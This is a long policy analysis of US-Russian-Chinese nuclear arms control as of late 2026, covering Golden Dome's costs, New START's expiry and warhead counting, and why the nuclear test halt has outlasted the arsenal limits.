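In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile defence against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which included Russia and China. American programmes since 2002 had been designed mainly to stop a small attack, such as one by North Korea. In May 2025 Trump said that the new system, now called Golden Dome, would cost $175 billion and take about three years.

The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, now puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over twenty years. The two figures cover different periods and probably different systems. Guetlein says that outside analysts do not understand his design, but the Pentagon refused to brief the budget office on it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation,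 Rogue Attacks* (2026).

More than 60 per cent of the budget office's estimate is for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could attack only ten missiles at once. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the office's explanation. The interceptors would have to hit a missile within three to five minutes, while its engines were still burning. To be close enough, they would have to fly in low orbits, where satellites cannot stay above one place. Keeping 20 within reach of possible launch sites, two for each missile, would therefore take 7,800, or 390 in orbit for every one in position. Air resistance would bring each satellite down after about five years, so the United States would need some 30,000 over twenty years.

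A rival could offset this layer fairly cheaply by adding ten missiles and launching them with the rest. The budget office expects that Russia or China could already overwhelm the whole system but might still build more missiles to be sure. If either did, the defence would make a ceiling harder to agree on even though it could not stop a full attack.

The Pentagon has since narrowed its first goal. Guetlein said on 17 September 2026 that the priority was defending against an attack by a "rogue" state or a coercive "decapitation" strike against the country's leaders. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect existing systems, and the second, due by 2035, would add new technology. Twelve companies have passed the first ground tests in a prize competition for space interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. The Pentagon has not yet decided whether a full constellation is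 feasible.

Golden Dome's funding is also uncertain. Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.1 billion through a separate bill that may never pass and only $398 million through the regular budget. Guetlein warned in August that the programme was at risk without an agreement on funding. In November, Senate appropriators proposed adding $9.4 billion to the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026) reported that the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under stopgap funding.

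China has more reason than Russia to worry about a modest defence because it has fewer warheads. If an arsenal of 600, roughly China's total, faced the first strike and the 100 interceptors in the example, 60 warheads would survive and 20 would get through, compared with 100 from an arsenal of 1,500. Kimball (2026) writes that China is enlarging its arsenal to keep its ability to retaliate, and that new American interceptors would make cuts in offensive weapons harder. China's build-up began before Golden Dome, but the programme gives China another reason to refuse a ceiling near its present numbers. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the programme's most ambitious parts in return for Chinese concessions. That would revive the bargain of 1972, and a deal would probably be easier to reach before the United States has thousands of interceptors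 in orbit.

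## New START: suspension, expiry and what followed

Russia signed New START in 2010 despite its objections to American missile defences. There is no public evidence that either Russia or the United States went far above the treaty's limits, before or after it expired on 5 February 2026.

### What the two sides counted

The treaty allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed launchers, counting land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers together. It also limited deployed and non-deployed launchers to a combined 800. A country with 700 deployed launchers could keep only 100 others, such as empty silos or the tubes of a submarine under repair. The Federation of American Scientists explains that without this limit, either side could have kept more spare launchers and expanded quickly.

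Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of the missiles, launchers, bombers and deployed warheads at each base. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between these exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its factory. They had sent more than 25,000 such notices by early 2023.

Each side could also carry out 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts had to tell inspectors how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose one to check. One check proved little, but repeated checks made cheating risky. If a country had secretly put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty checks over two years an 88 per cent chance.

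### How a count of 1,550 could mean 2,450

Because each bomber counted as one warhead, a country with 1,490 warheads on missiles and 60 bombers would have been at the limit. If each bomber carried 16 weapons, the real total would have been 2,450.

The real gap was smaller, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, estimate the two arsenals in January 2026. Applying New START's rules to their figures gives these totals:

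| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads on missiles | 1,370 | 1,596 |
| Bombers, counted as one warhead each | about 50 | up to 60 |
| Total by New START's rules | about 1,420 | up to 1,656 |
| Weapons stored at bomber bases | 300 | 200 |
| Missile warheads plus weapons at bomber bases | 1,670 | 1,796 |
| Other strategic warheads, in central storage | 1,830 | 810 |
| Tactical (shorter-range) weapons | 200 | 1,794 |
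| All usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 |

The American total of 1,420 almost matches the last figure the United States published, 1,419 in March 2023. The Russian total is above the treaty's limit of 1,550, although the treaty was still in force that January. This is weak evidence of a violation, because Kristensen and Korda had just raised their estimate of Russia's deployed warheads and have to guess how many each missile carries. Russia has about 500 missiles ready for use, so an error of one warhead on every fifth missile would change the total by 100.

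The treaty's count covered well under half of either country's usable warheads.

### Disputes over the numbers

Russia's main complaint was about launchers that the United States had converted to non-nuclear use. To get down to the limit of 800, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines, and the air force removed the nuclear equipment from 41 B-52 bombers. Converted launchers did not count towards the limit if they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia said it could not confirm this and suspected that the Americans could reverse the changes. It also objected that the United States had excluded four silos by calling them training silos. By adding the 56 tubes, 41 bombers and four silos, Russia calculated that the United States was 101 over the limit.

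The United States replied that its conversions met the treaty's requirements. But in July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to expire. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years. Russia was therefore right that the United States could reverse the tube conversions, though not quickly.

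The United States complained about Russian weapons that the treaty did not cover. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno raised them the day after it expired, in the speech in which he accused China of a secret nuclear test. He said that Russia's advantage in tactical weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia has about nine times as many of these weapons as the United States. DiNanno also wanted a new agreement to cover Russia's novel strategic weapons, such as its nuclear-powered torpedo.

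None of this was a Russian violation, since the United States had accepted a treaty without tactical weapons in 2010. Covering such weapons in a treaty would also be difficult, because Russia normally keeps its tactical warheads in storage. A limit on deployed warheads would not affect them, and New START gave inspectors no access to central depots.

The State Department suspected Russia of slightly exceeding the warhead limit at times in 2024. With inspections suspended, the department relied on national technical means (American satellites and other sensors). A small excess could have been unintentional. One of Russia's newer submarines carries 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, so loading one could add as many as 96 warheads before Russia removed others elsewhere.

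### From the pandemic to the suspension

Washington and Moscow paused inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus pandemic. The treaty was due to expire in February 2021. Late in 2020 President Trump proposed a short extension if Russia accepted a freeze on warheads and new ways of checking it, but Russia rejected the offer. President Biden agreed to a full five-year extension two weeks after taking office.

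The United States tried to restart inspections in August 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine, but Russia refused. It said Western sanctions on flights and visas would stop its own inspectors from reaching American bases. That December, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian base for nuclear bombers. On 21 February 2023, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack such bases while asking to inspect them. Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and Britain and France joined arms control talks.

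The treaty allowed a party to withdraw but said nothing about suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. Russia promised to respect the numerical limits anyway. Putin thus ended the inspections and data sharing that revealed most about his forces, while keeping limits that also restrained the United States. In March 2023 a senior Russian diplomat said that Russia had stopped sharing all information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Moscow soon clarified that it would still announce long-range missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. The United States withheld its own data in response and stopped most of its notices that June.

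### Putin's offer and the expiry

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. Accepting would have required little of the United States at first, because both countries had based their plans for new weapons on New START's limits. But the offer included no verification and nothing about China, the two issues American critics of the treaty cared about most.

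American and Russian negotiators reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi just before the treaty expired, and the Kremlin confirmed the discussion. On the day of the expiry, Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of an extension. Asked on 17 February whether the two sides had made a deal, Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw said, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

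Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, later blamed the United States for not extending New START and said it wanted to be free to deploy more warheads, according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). His complaint is slightly misleading, since the treaty's terms did not allow a second extension. The two governments would have needed a new treaty or an informal promise. But American officials did want to be free to deploy more warheads. DiNanno said in February that the United States had reserve warheads it could deploy if the president ordered it.

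### China, Britain and France

New START's negotiators could largely ignore China in 2010, when it had roughly 240 warheads. It now has about 620 by Kristensen and Korda's estimate for January 2026, or about 600 according to Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, published in July. The difference is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. The other two arsenals that affect a US-Russian limit are smaller:

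| Country | Usable warheads, January 2026 | Deployed | Plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | about 34 | The Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030 |
| France | 290 | 280 | President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in March 2026 |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | The government raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021 |

China already has about 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, more than either the United States or Russia. About 320 of these are new silos, many of which are probably empty. The Pentagon said in December 2025 that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its three new silo fields. A Chinese stockpile of 1,000 warheads would still be only about a quarter the size of the American or Russian one, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026).

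*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) argues from Chinese sources that the size of China's force has always followed its leaders' view of who their main enemy is. On this reading, China is adapting an old strategy to a stronger opponent, whereas many people in Washington see the build-up as a race to match the United States. The difference matters for arms control because a China that mainly wants to be sure of retaliating might accept a lower number of weapons if the United States limited its missile defences, but a China that wants equality would not.

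A simple example shows why limits covering only two countries became harder to agree on. Suppose the United States wanted 620 more deployed warheads than Russia, to match China's 620 as well, and Russia wanted 400 more than the United States, to match the 400 that Britain and France deploy. No pair of limits could satisfy both countries.

Neither government has made its demand in exactly these terms, and neither needs to match all its rivals to deter them. The Soviet Union also wanted to count British and French weapons in the 1980s, but Gorbachev dropped this demand to get the INF Treaty. Leaders could therefore overcome the obstacle of numbers if they wanted an agreement enough. However, Russia's argument has become somewhat stronger, because Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, and neither now publishes the size of its arsenal.

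Bringing China in would create new problems. China says the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts. An equal limit of 1,550 warheads would allow China to more than double its arsenal, while a limit at today's levels would make its inferiority permanent. New START's counting method would also work poorly for China because it keeps most of its warheads away from its missiles, so a limit on deployed warheads would cover only a few dozen.

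Kimball suggests that the five countries instead freeze the number of strategic launchers they deploy. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Each government could check the freeze with its own satellites. But the freeze would allow the United States and Russia to put more warheads on the missiles they already have.

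### How fast each side could add warheads

The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many stored warheads each country could put back on its missiles and bombers:

| Weapons | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | About 400 | About 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400 to 500 in practice, 800 to 900 at most | 200 to 300 |
| Bombers | Up to 800 weapons available | Hundreds |

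The United States could arm its bombers fastest, because hundreds of weapons are already at the bomber bases and crews could load them within days or weeks. Doing so would increase the risk of an accident or a terrorist attack. Adding warheads to submarine missiles would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port. About half of the US Air Force's 400 land-based missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, but adding them would take even longer and need workers and money that the Air Force is already short of.

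The United States would probably not load every submarine missile with the maximum number of warheads. Commanders can't fire just one or two warheads from a missile carrying eight, so they prefer to keep a variety of loads. Under the practical estimates for land-based and submarine missiles together, the number of warheads on American missiles would rise from about 1,370 to between 2,170 and 2,270.

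The Russian figure for land-based missiles may be too high. Kristensen and Korda estimated in January that Russia could add only about 200 warheads to these missiles, because they assume it has already deployed more than earlier estimates suggested. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned senators in February 2026 that Russia could get ahead if both sides started adding warheads. The estimates suggest that the United States could add more warheads in the long run, so any Russian advantage would have to come from acting faster. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that Russia faces similar practical constraints, so a Russian lead is possible but far from certain.

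### Restraint without a treaty

In February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, promised to observe the old limits as long as the United States did, and said he had reason to believe that the Americans were in no hurry to exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise, but neither government has announced an increase above the limits. Kimball's launcher counts from October fit the old limit of 800. That same month Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration "would be right to upload warheads", so supporters of a larger deployment were still making their case eight months after the treaty expired.

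Practical difficulties may explain this restraint as well as Lavrov's promise does. Adding warheads to missiles takes time, and both countries are behind schedule with their new weapons. SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the years ahead.

Outsiders would find it hard to tell when that happened. When the treaty ended, the public lost its main official source of numbers, and each government now has to estimate what the other has deployed. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the two sides cooperate so that satellites can track missiles and bombers without inspectors on the ground. This could work well for launchers, but a missile looks much the same from above whether it carries one warhead or three. Satellites would therefore be least useful for detecting added warheads, the quickest kind of build-up.

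Talks have made little progress. Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China when he met Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, but the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention his proposal. Four days later the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said US-Russian talks should have resumed "yesterday" and would need long, careful work by experts, according to AsiaOne's *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'* (2026). He added that China had so far considered its participation neither necessary nor possible, the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported.

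Two days before the treaty expired, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said that the United States would have to improve its whole approach to Russia before talks could start. China also links nuclear talks to wider relations, and broke off talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan and trade restrictions. American and Chinese officials have since discussed China's nuclear forces and testing at a lower level. During the Cold War, by contrast, Washington and Moscow often negotiated about nuclear weapons while they quarrelled about other things.

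The three presidents' declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It set no date for the promised dialogue on nuclear risks and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said at the start of the meeting that giving up nuclear weapons was "not an easy thing to do". Putin acknowledged afterward that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

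## Explanations for the different fates of the test halt and the arsenal limits

No treaty in force backs either the halt in nuclear testing or the present restraint on strategic warheads. The test halt has lasted thirty years without one. The warhead limits have been without a treaty for ten months, and outsiders cannot tell how closely Russia and the United States are keeping to them.

The difference probably has three main causes. The states most able to test had little left to gain from more tests. Other countries can detect a large explosion much more easily than an extra warhead. A nuclear power can also ignore a newcomer's test more easily than a newcomer's growing arsenal.

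### What the accusers could see

Accusations of cheating ended very differently depending on what the accuser could observe:

| Dispute | What observers saw | Did the sides have to agree on a number? | How long it ran | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet return to testing, 1961 | An explosion, detected by American sensors | No | No dispute, since Moscow had announced it | The United States resumed testing |
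| Leaks from underground tests after 1963 | Radioactive debris abroad, detected by both superpowers | No | On and off for decades | Both sides overlooked them |
| Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit | Seismic signals, recorded by the United States | Yes, the yield | Until the late 1980s | Joint measurements, then ratification in 1990 |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | A building, photographed by an American satellite | No | 1983 to 1989 | The Soviet Union admitted the violation |
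| North Korea's tests, 2006 to 2017 | Seismic signals, recorded worldwide | No | No dispute over the facts | UN sanctions |
| Russia's 9M729 missile | Flights from two kinds of launcher, tracked by US intelligence | Yes, the range | 2013 to 2019 | The United States left the INF Treaty |
| American launchers in Romania | The launchers, but not their software | No | Until 2019 | Unsettled when the treaty ended |
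| Converted American launchers | Submarine tubes and bombers that Russia said it could not check | Yes, how many counted | Until 2026 | Unsettled when New START expired |
| Russian warheads above the New START limit | Unpublished American intelligence | Yes, the total | Until 2026 | Unsettled when New START expired |
| Very small Russian tests | Unpublished American intelligence | No | Since 2019 | Unsettled |
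| Tremor near Lop Nur, June 2020 | Faint seismic signals | No | Since February 2026 | Unsettled |

Only one of the four disputes over a number ended in agreement, and that agreement required joint measurements at the two sides' test sites. But three of the disputes that involved no number also went unresolved. In those three, the decisive fact was hidden, such as the software in a launcher or the kind of chain reaction in a steel chamber. The outcome seems to have depended more on whether the accuser could point to the violation than on whether the rule contained a number.

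### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty required new early-warning radars to stand at the edge of the country and face outwards. In July 1983 an American spy satellite detected a ten-storey radar deep in Siberia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site*. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that it stood almost 3,000 miles from the Soviet Union's north-eastern border. Builders had been working on it for several years by then, so even a structure that large had gone unnoticed for a while.

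The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, but a Soviet official privately admitted in a note of December 1986 that the radar broke the treaty because its antenna faced inwards. Moscow also made countercharges about American radars. A Soviet paper, *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, pointed to a new one at Thule in Greenland, and the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* describes similar complaints about one planned for Fylingdales in England. In 1987 the Soviet government let visitors tour the Krasnoyarsk site.

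The Soviet Union then offered to dismantle the radar if the United States promised to observe the ABM Treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Mikhail Gorbachev later proposed turning it into an international space research centre. The United States refused to bargain. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* records that the U.S. delegation to the August 1988 treaty review had orders to seek the radar's dismantling without negotiating over it. Asia Times reported that Washington also tied progress in other nuclear talks to the issue.

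In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told parliament that the radar was an "open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He also announced that the radar would be demolished.

A photograph showed where the radar stood and which way it faced, so the two sides did not have to estimate either and could argue only about its purpose. The remedy was to demolish the radar, which satellites could also observe. The dispute over the 9M729 missile was much harder to settle because the missile could move and photographs could not show its range.

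Even so, the dispute lasted six years. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought it had become a matter of "face". The dispute ended only when Soviet leaders wanted the ABM Treaty and better relations more than they wanted the radar. Confessing also helped the Soviets because President Reagan had used the violation to argue for his missile defence programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow*. Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2013) that hawks in Reagan's administration had drawn up a long, mostly exaggerated list of Soviet violations to block new agreements. The Krasnoyarsk radar was harder to dismiss than the rest of the list because anyone with a satellite could check it.

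The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) criticizes the United States for usually being reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This fairly describes the ten years between the first American suspicions about the 9M729 missile and the decision to leave the INF Treaty. But in the Krasnoyarsk case, the United States complained at once, stayed in the ABM Treaty and eventually got its way.

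The radar case shows that limits on objects, as well as limits on events, can be easy to enforce if the objects are large and stay in one place. Launchers in silos come close to meeting these conditions, but warheads are small and can be moved.

### Schelling's case for yes-or-no lines

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining between enemies, offered a reason to expect bans to hold better than ceilings. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes puzzles he gave to people who could not talk to their partners. In one, each partner claimed a share of $100, and both got their claims only if the total was no more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 asked for exactly $50. In another, two commanders had to pick the same line on a map to avoid a battle. About six in ten people drew it along the river, and almost all the others chose lines nobody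 else chose.

Schelling concluded that people who must guess each other's expectations settle on whatever stands out. He thought this also explains where negotiators stop conceding. A negotiator who has demanded 60 per cent can drop to 50 and refuse to go lower, but one who drops to 49 seems likely to keep conceding, because there is no obvious reason to stop at 49 rather than 48.

His main military example was poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe did not use in the Second World War. "No gas" needed no explanation, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, and enemies at war could hardly discuss them.

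He made this argument mainly about tacit agreements, which the parties reach without formal talks, and thought it applied less strongly to open negotiations. It is therefore more relevant to moratoria than to treaties such as START I, whose negotiators spent years writing down exactly what counted.

Schelling (2005) later applied the idea to the use of nuclear weapons in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*. He attributed most people's rejection of even a very small atomic bomb to the fear that no natural stopping place would remain once anyone had used one. He recalled a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by setting off tiny hydrogen bombs in underground caverns, which American arms control and energy experts all dismissed without feeling any need to argue. He also thought that a tradition such as not using nuclear weapons gains strength with every year it lasts, and that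 "tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones". He thought the strongest argument for the CTBT was that it would reinforce the aversion to using nuclear weapons.

Large tests fit his argument well. In 1995 and 1996 the five long-established nuclear powers could not agree on an exemption for small explosions, so they settled on having no exemption. Russia has since treated the limit as shared, promising not to break it first. Horschig (2025), in *Fragile Consensus?*, counted at least 11 threats to test this century, but most statements about resuming tests were conditional or came from former officials.

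The argument is weaker for very small tests. The zero-yield standard is physically precise, but rivals can coordinate around a limit only if they can all tell when someone crosses it, and outsiders cannot tell whether a tiny underground experiment does.

Schelling also warned that people who dislike such a line may weaken it on minor occasions so that they can cross it more easily when it matters. His example was John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, who apparently saw the 1954 siege of French troops at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam as a chance to make atomic bombs acceptable. A tiny American test "on an equal basis" with alleged Russian and Chinese ones could weaken the test ban in the same way, even if nobody intended it to.

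The INF Treaty ended even though its limit was zero, which stands out as clearly as any limit can. The parties still had to agree on a missile's range to know whether the treaty covered it, and a clearer definition would not have removed the American wish to match China's missiles. The test moratoria of 1958 and 1985 had the clearest line of all, yet each lasted less than three years. Schelling's argument helps explain where rivals draw a line, but they must also want to observe the limit for it to last.

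Some ceilings have also held up better than a simple reading of Schelling would suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union broadly kept to the SALT limits for years without a binding treaty, and Russia has promised to do the same with New START's. This fits Schelling's theory, because he thought precedents stand out too. Before 2010 there was nothing special about a limit of 1,550 warheads, but New START made it the obvious figure. The limit's main weakness is that either country could gradually increase to 1,600 without the other being sure.

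### Inspections that reveal too much

A country needs inspectors to count another country's warheads, and those inspectors may see more than the warheads. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms limits. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side gains a military advantage.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the state that might arm would lose its share of the saving if it were found out. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, cheating is not worthwhile if:

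[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that the secret programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch it if it does not succeed. S is the largest reward for compliance that the cheater could lose, G is its gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from discovery, which includes the case of success because a successful programme also becomes known.

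Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 30 and k is 1. If success is worth 100, the right side is 9, and monitors must catch at least 22 per cent of unfinished programmes. Doubling the value of success to 200 raises the right side to 19 and the required minimum to 59 per cent.

Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a ban on all nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a country's first secret bomb changes the balance of power more than its hundred-and-first. This greater gain from cheating complicates the usual view that zero is the easiest limit to check. A test ban on the established nuclear powers avoids most of this difficulty, because one small secret test would gain them little.

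States can agree to limits without inspectors when satellites and sensors are good enough. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in plain view, without inspections. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the early 1980s, talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled over an American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections, which American officials later decided they could not accept themselves. The INF Treaty became possible once negotiators agreed on narrower access. At the one factory concerned, a sensor could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

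Coe and Vaynman argue that states make few arms agreements because inspections can expose military secrets. The same problem can also end an agreement. After Ukrainian drones hit a Russian bomber base, letting Americans inspect such bases looked more dangerous to Moscow, although the treaty had not changed. This was probably not the only reason Russia suspended the treaty, since it had already refused inspections before the attack. The test halt was less vulnerable to the war because seismometers outside a country can detect its large tests. Checking for very small tests would require letting foreigners put detectors in the test tunnels, which raises the same worry about secrets.

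### Cheap compliance and frozen leads

States may have stopped testing because it was no longer worth much to them. The timing supports this explanation. The 1958 moratorium failed while designers still needed explosions, the 1963 treaty let them keep testing underground, and the present halt began only as the Cold War ended.

Ease of compliance also helps to explain why countries respected the SALT II and New START limits, which left room for most of the weapons they planned. Deployed forces have apparently stayed close to New START's limits since it expired, so ease of compliance may explain both countries' behaviour under both kinds of limit. It does not explain why New START lost its inspections while its limits were still easy to meet.

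The explanation is strongest for the United States and Russia, which have the most test data. China has far less, and India may have been left with a faulty hydrogen bomb. Their restraint must therefore have had other causes too, such as India's access to nuclear trade.

A related explanation is that the leading states wanted to freeze their lead. This may apply to the United States, which has unmatched test data, but it does not explain why China, which is behind, also stopped. A lead can also give a state a reason to leave an agreement. The United States left the ABM Treaty when it had the money and technology to build the defences that the treaty banned. A lead makes a limit attractive mainly when the leader has already finished most of what the limit would stop, so this explanation is better understood as a special case of states complying with limits that require them to give up little.

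### Rivals outside the agreement

Each country judges a limit on its arsenal by comparing its forces with everyone else's. Several hundred new Chinese warheads may therefore change how many the United States wants, whereas an Indian or North Korean test does not. China's missiles gave the United States a strong reason to leave the INF Treaty, and China's growing arsenal is one of the main obstacles to replacing New START. President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty partly because he wanted defences against small attacks by countries outside the treaty.

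Outsiders have sometimes mattered to test bans too. Pakistan answered India's tests with its own, and French tests gave the Soviet Union at least a pretext for resuming testing in 1961. Outsiders also did not always prevent limits on arsenals. China, Britain and France all had nuclear weapons when the superpowers signed SALT I and START I, but their arsenals were too small to matter much. The explanation therefore depends partly on the size of the outsiders' arsenals, and it is convincing for the recent failures.

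### End dates, exits and escape clauses

Eight of the test bans and arsenal limits since 1958 took effect as treaties. Four had a fixed end date (SALT I, START I, SORT and New START), and none of those is still in force. The other four either had no end date or renewed automatically. Two of them, the test bans of 1963 and 1974, are still in force. The United States withdrew from the other two, the ABM and INF treaties.

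The pattern is partly true by definition, because a treaty with an end date stops unless governments act. End dates may also reflect governments' doubts. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, describes a fixed term as a kind of insurance for states that cannot tell whether an agreement will keep benefiting them. If negotiators choose short terms when they expect circumstances to change, those changes could have ended the arsenal limits even without an end date. The United States and Russia might not have signed New START if it had to be permanent.

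Fixed terms are also common. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Barbara Koremenos's book on treaty design, examines a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations. The typical agreement in the sample has a fixed term, as do more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements.

About 70 per cent of the agreements in her sample allow withdrawal, but only 19 per cent have an escape clause, which lets a state set aside an obligation for a time without leaving the agreement. New START had no such clause. A clause allowing a pause in inspections during a crisis might have kept the data exchanges going. But Russia chose to stop the data exchanges too, so it may not have wanted to pause only inspections.

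The expiry date explains why New START ended in February 2026, but not why nothing replaced it. Washington and Moscow had extended the treaty just before it was due to expire in 2021, when relations were already poor. Some test halts also began with short terms, and President Clinton turned a nine-month American moratorium into an open-ended one. A deadline is most likely to end a limit when at least one government no longer wants the limit or wants something else in return for keeping it.

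### Public opposition and the norm against testing

Protest helped to end testing in Kazakhstan, and fallout gave families a reason to care. But opposition to arsenals was also enormous, and the European protests of 1983 did not keep the new American missiles out. Protesters may have had more influence over tests because they could rally around the date and place of each explosion, which they could not do with a missile sitting in a silo. Opposition explains how some of the halts began better than it explains why tests have stayed rare over the past thirty years, when there were few to protest against.

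The habit of not testing may by now have become a norm, a shared expectation that itself restrains governments. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms tend to survive arguments over how to apply them, as long as those arguments do not become permanent. Norms weaken when challengers dispute the central rule.

By this measure the norm against testing is still in fair condition. Russia and China deny that they have tested and do not claim a right to test. The American vote against the UN resolution supporting the CTBT in 2025 came closer to challenging the rule itself. There are other warning signs. The accusations against Russia are in their eighth year, so that dispute may be becoming permanent. Zimmermann and colleagues also found that the relative power of the challengers mattered in their historical cases, and here the possible challengers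 are the three strongest nuclear powers.

CSIS's *House of Cards?* argues that the norms against testing, using and spreading nuclear weapons support one another, so damage to one could weaken the rest. This gives many countries a stake in the test ban, whereas few outside Russia and the United States ever had a comparable stake in the 1,550-warhead limit.

The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* goes further and suggests that leaders should stop repeating that the CTBT is not in force, because doing so could weaken the norm against testing. But governments that play down the treaty's legal status would have less reason to bring it into force.

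The norm's contribution is hard to measure. It would be circular to infer the norm only from the absence of tests and then use it to explain that absence. Government statements are better evidence. Russian officials usually say they would test only if the United States did so first, which suggests that they expect to need an excuse.

### Few cases and tangled causes

The comparison rests on about a dozen agreements and moratoria, nearly all involving the same two countries. These cases are also not independent, because negotiators copied clauses from earlier treaties and leaders remembered earlier betrayals.

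Since 1996 the test halt has been a small sacrifice for the leading powers, open-ended, fairly easy to monitor and popular, all at the same time, so this period alone can't show which of these mattered most. Domestic politics also affected both kinds of limit. Jane Vaynman argues in a recent book that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make agreements between enemies possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026). Gorbachev's rise fits this argument well. He halted Soviet tests and signed both the INF Treaty and START I, so both kinds of limit may have succeeded in those years more because of him than because of their design.

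Comparisons between the two kinds of limit are also easily skewed, because people usually judge the test ban by behaviour and the arsenal ceilings by legal force. The CTBT would count as a failure if both had to be legally binding, while New START's limits might still count as a success if only behaviour mattered. Judged by either government's behaviour, the test halt has lasted longer, but the gap is smaller than the usual contrast between a lasting ban and defunct treaties suggests.

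### What would count against each explanation

Future events could separate some of these causes:

| Explanation | How well it survives | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance was cheap | Well for the United States and Russia, less well for China and India | Either of the first two carries out a large test although its experts see no technical need |
| Violations were easy to see | Well for large tests, badly for very small ones | Records show that both countries stayed near 1,550 warheads for many years without inspections |
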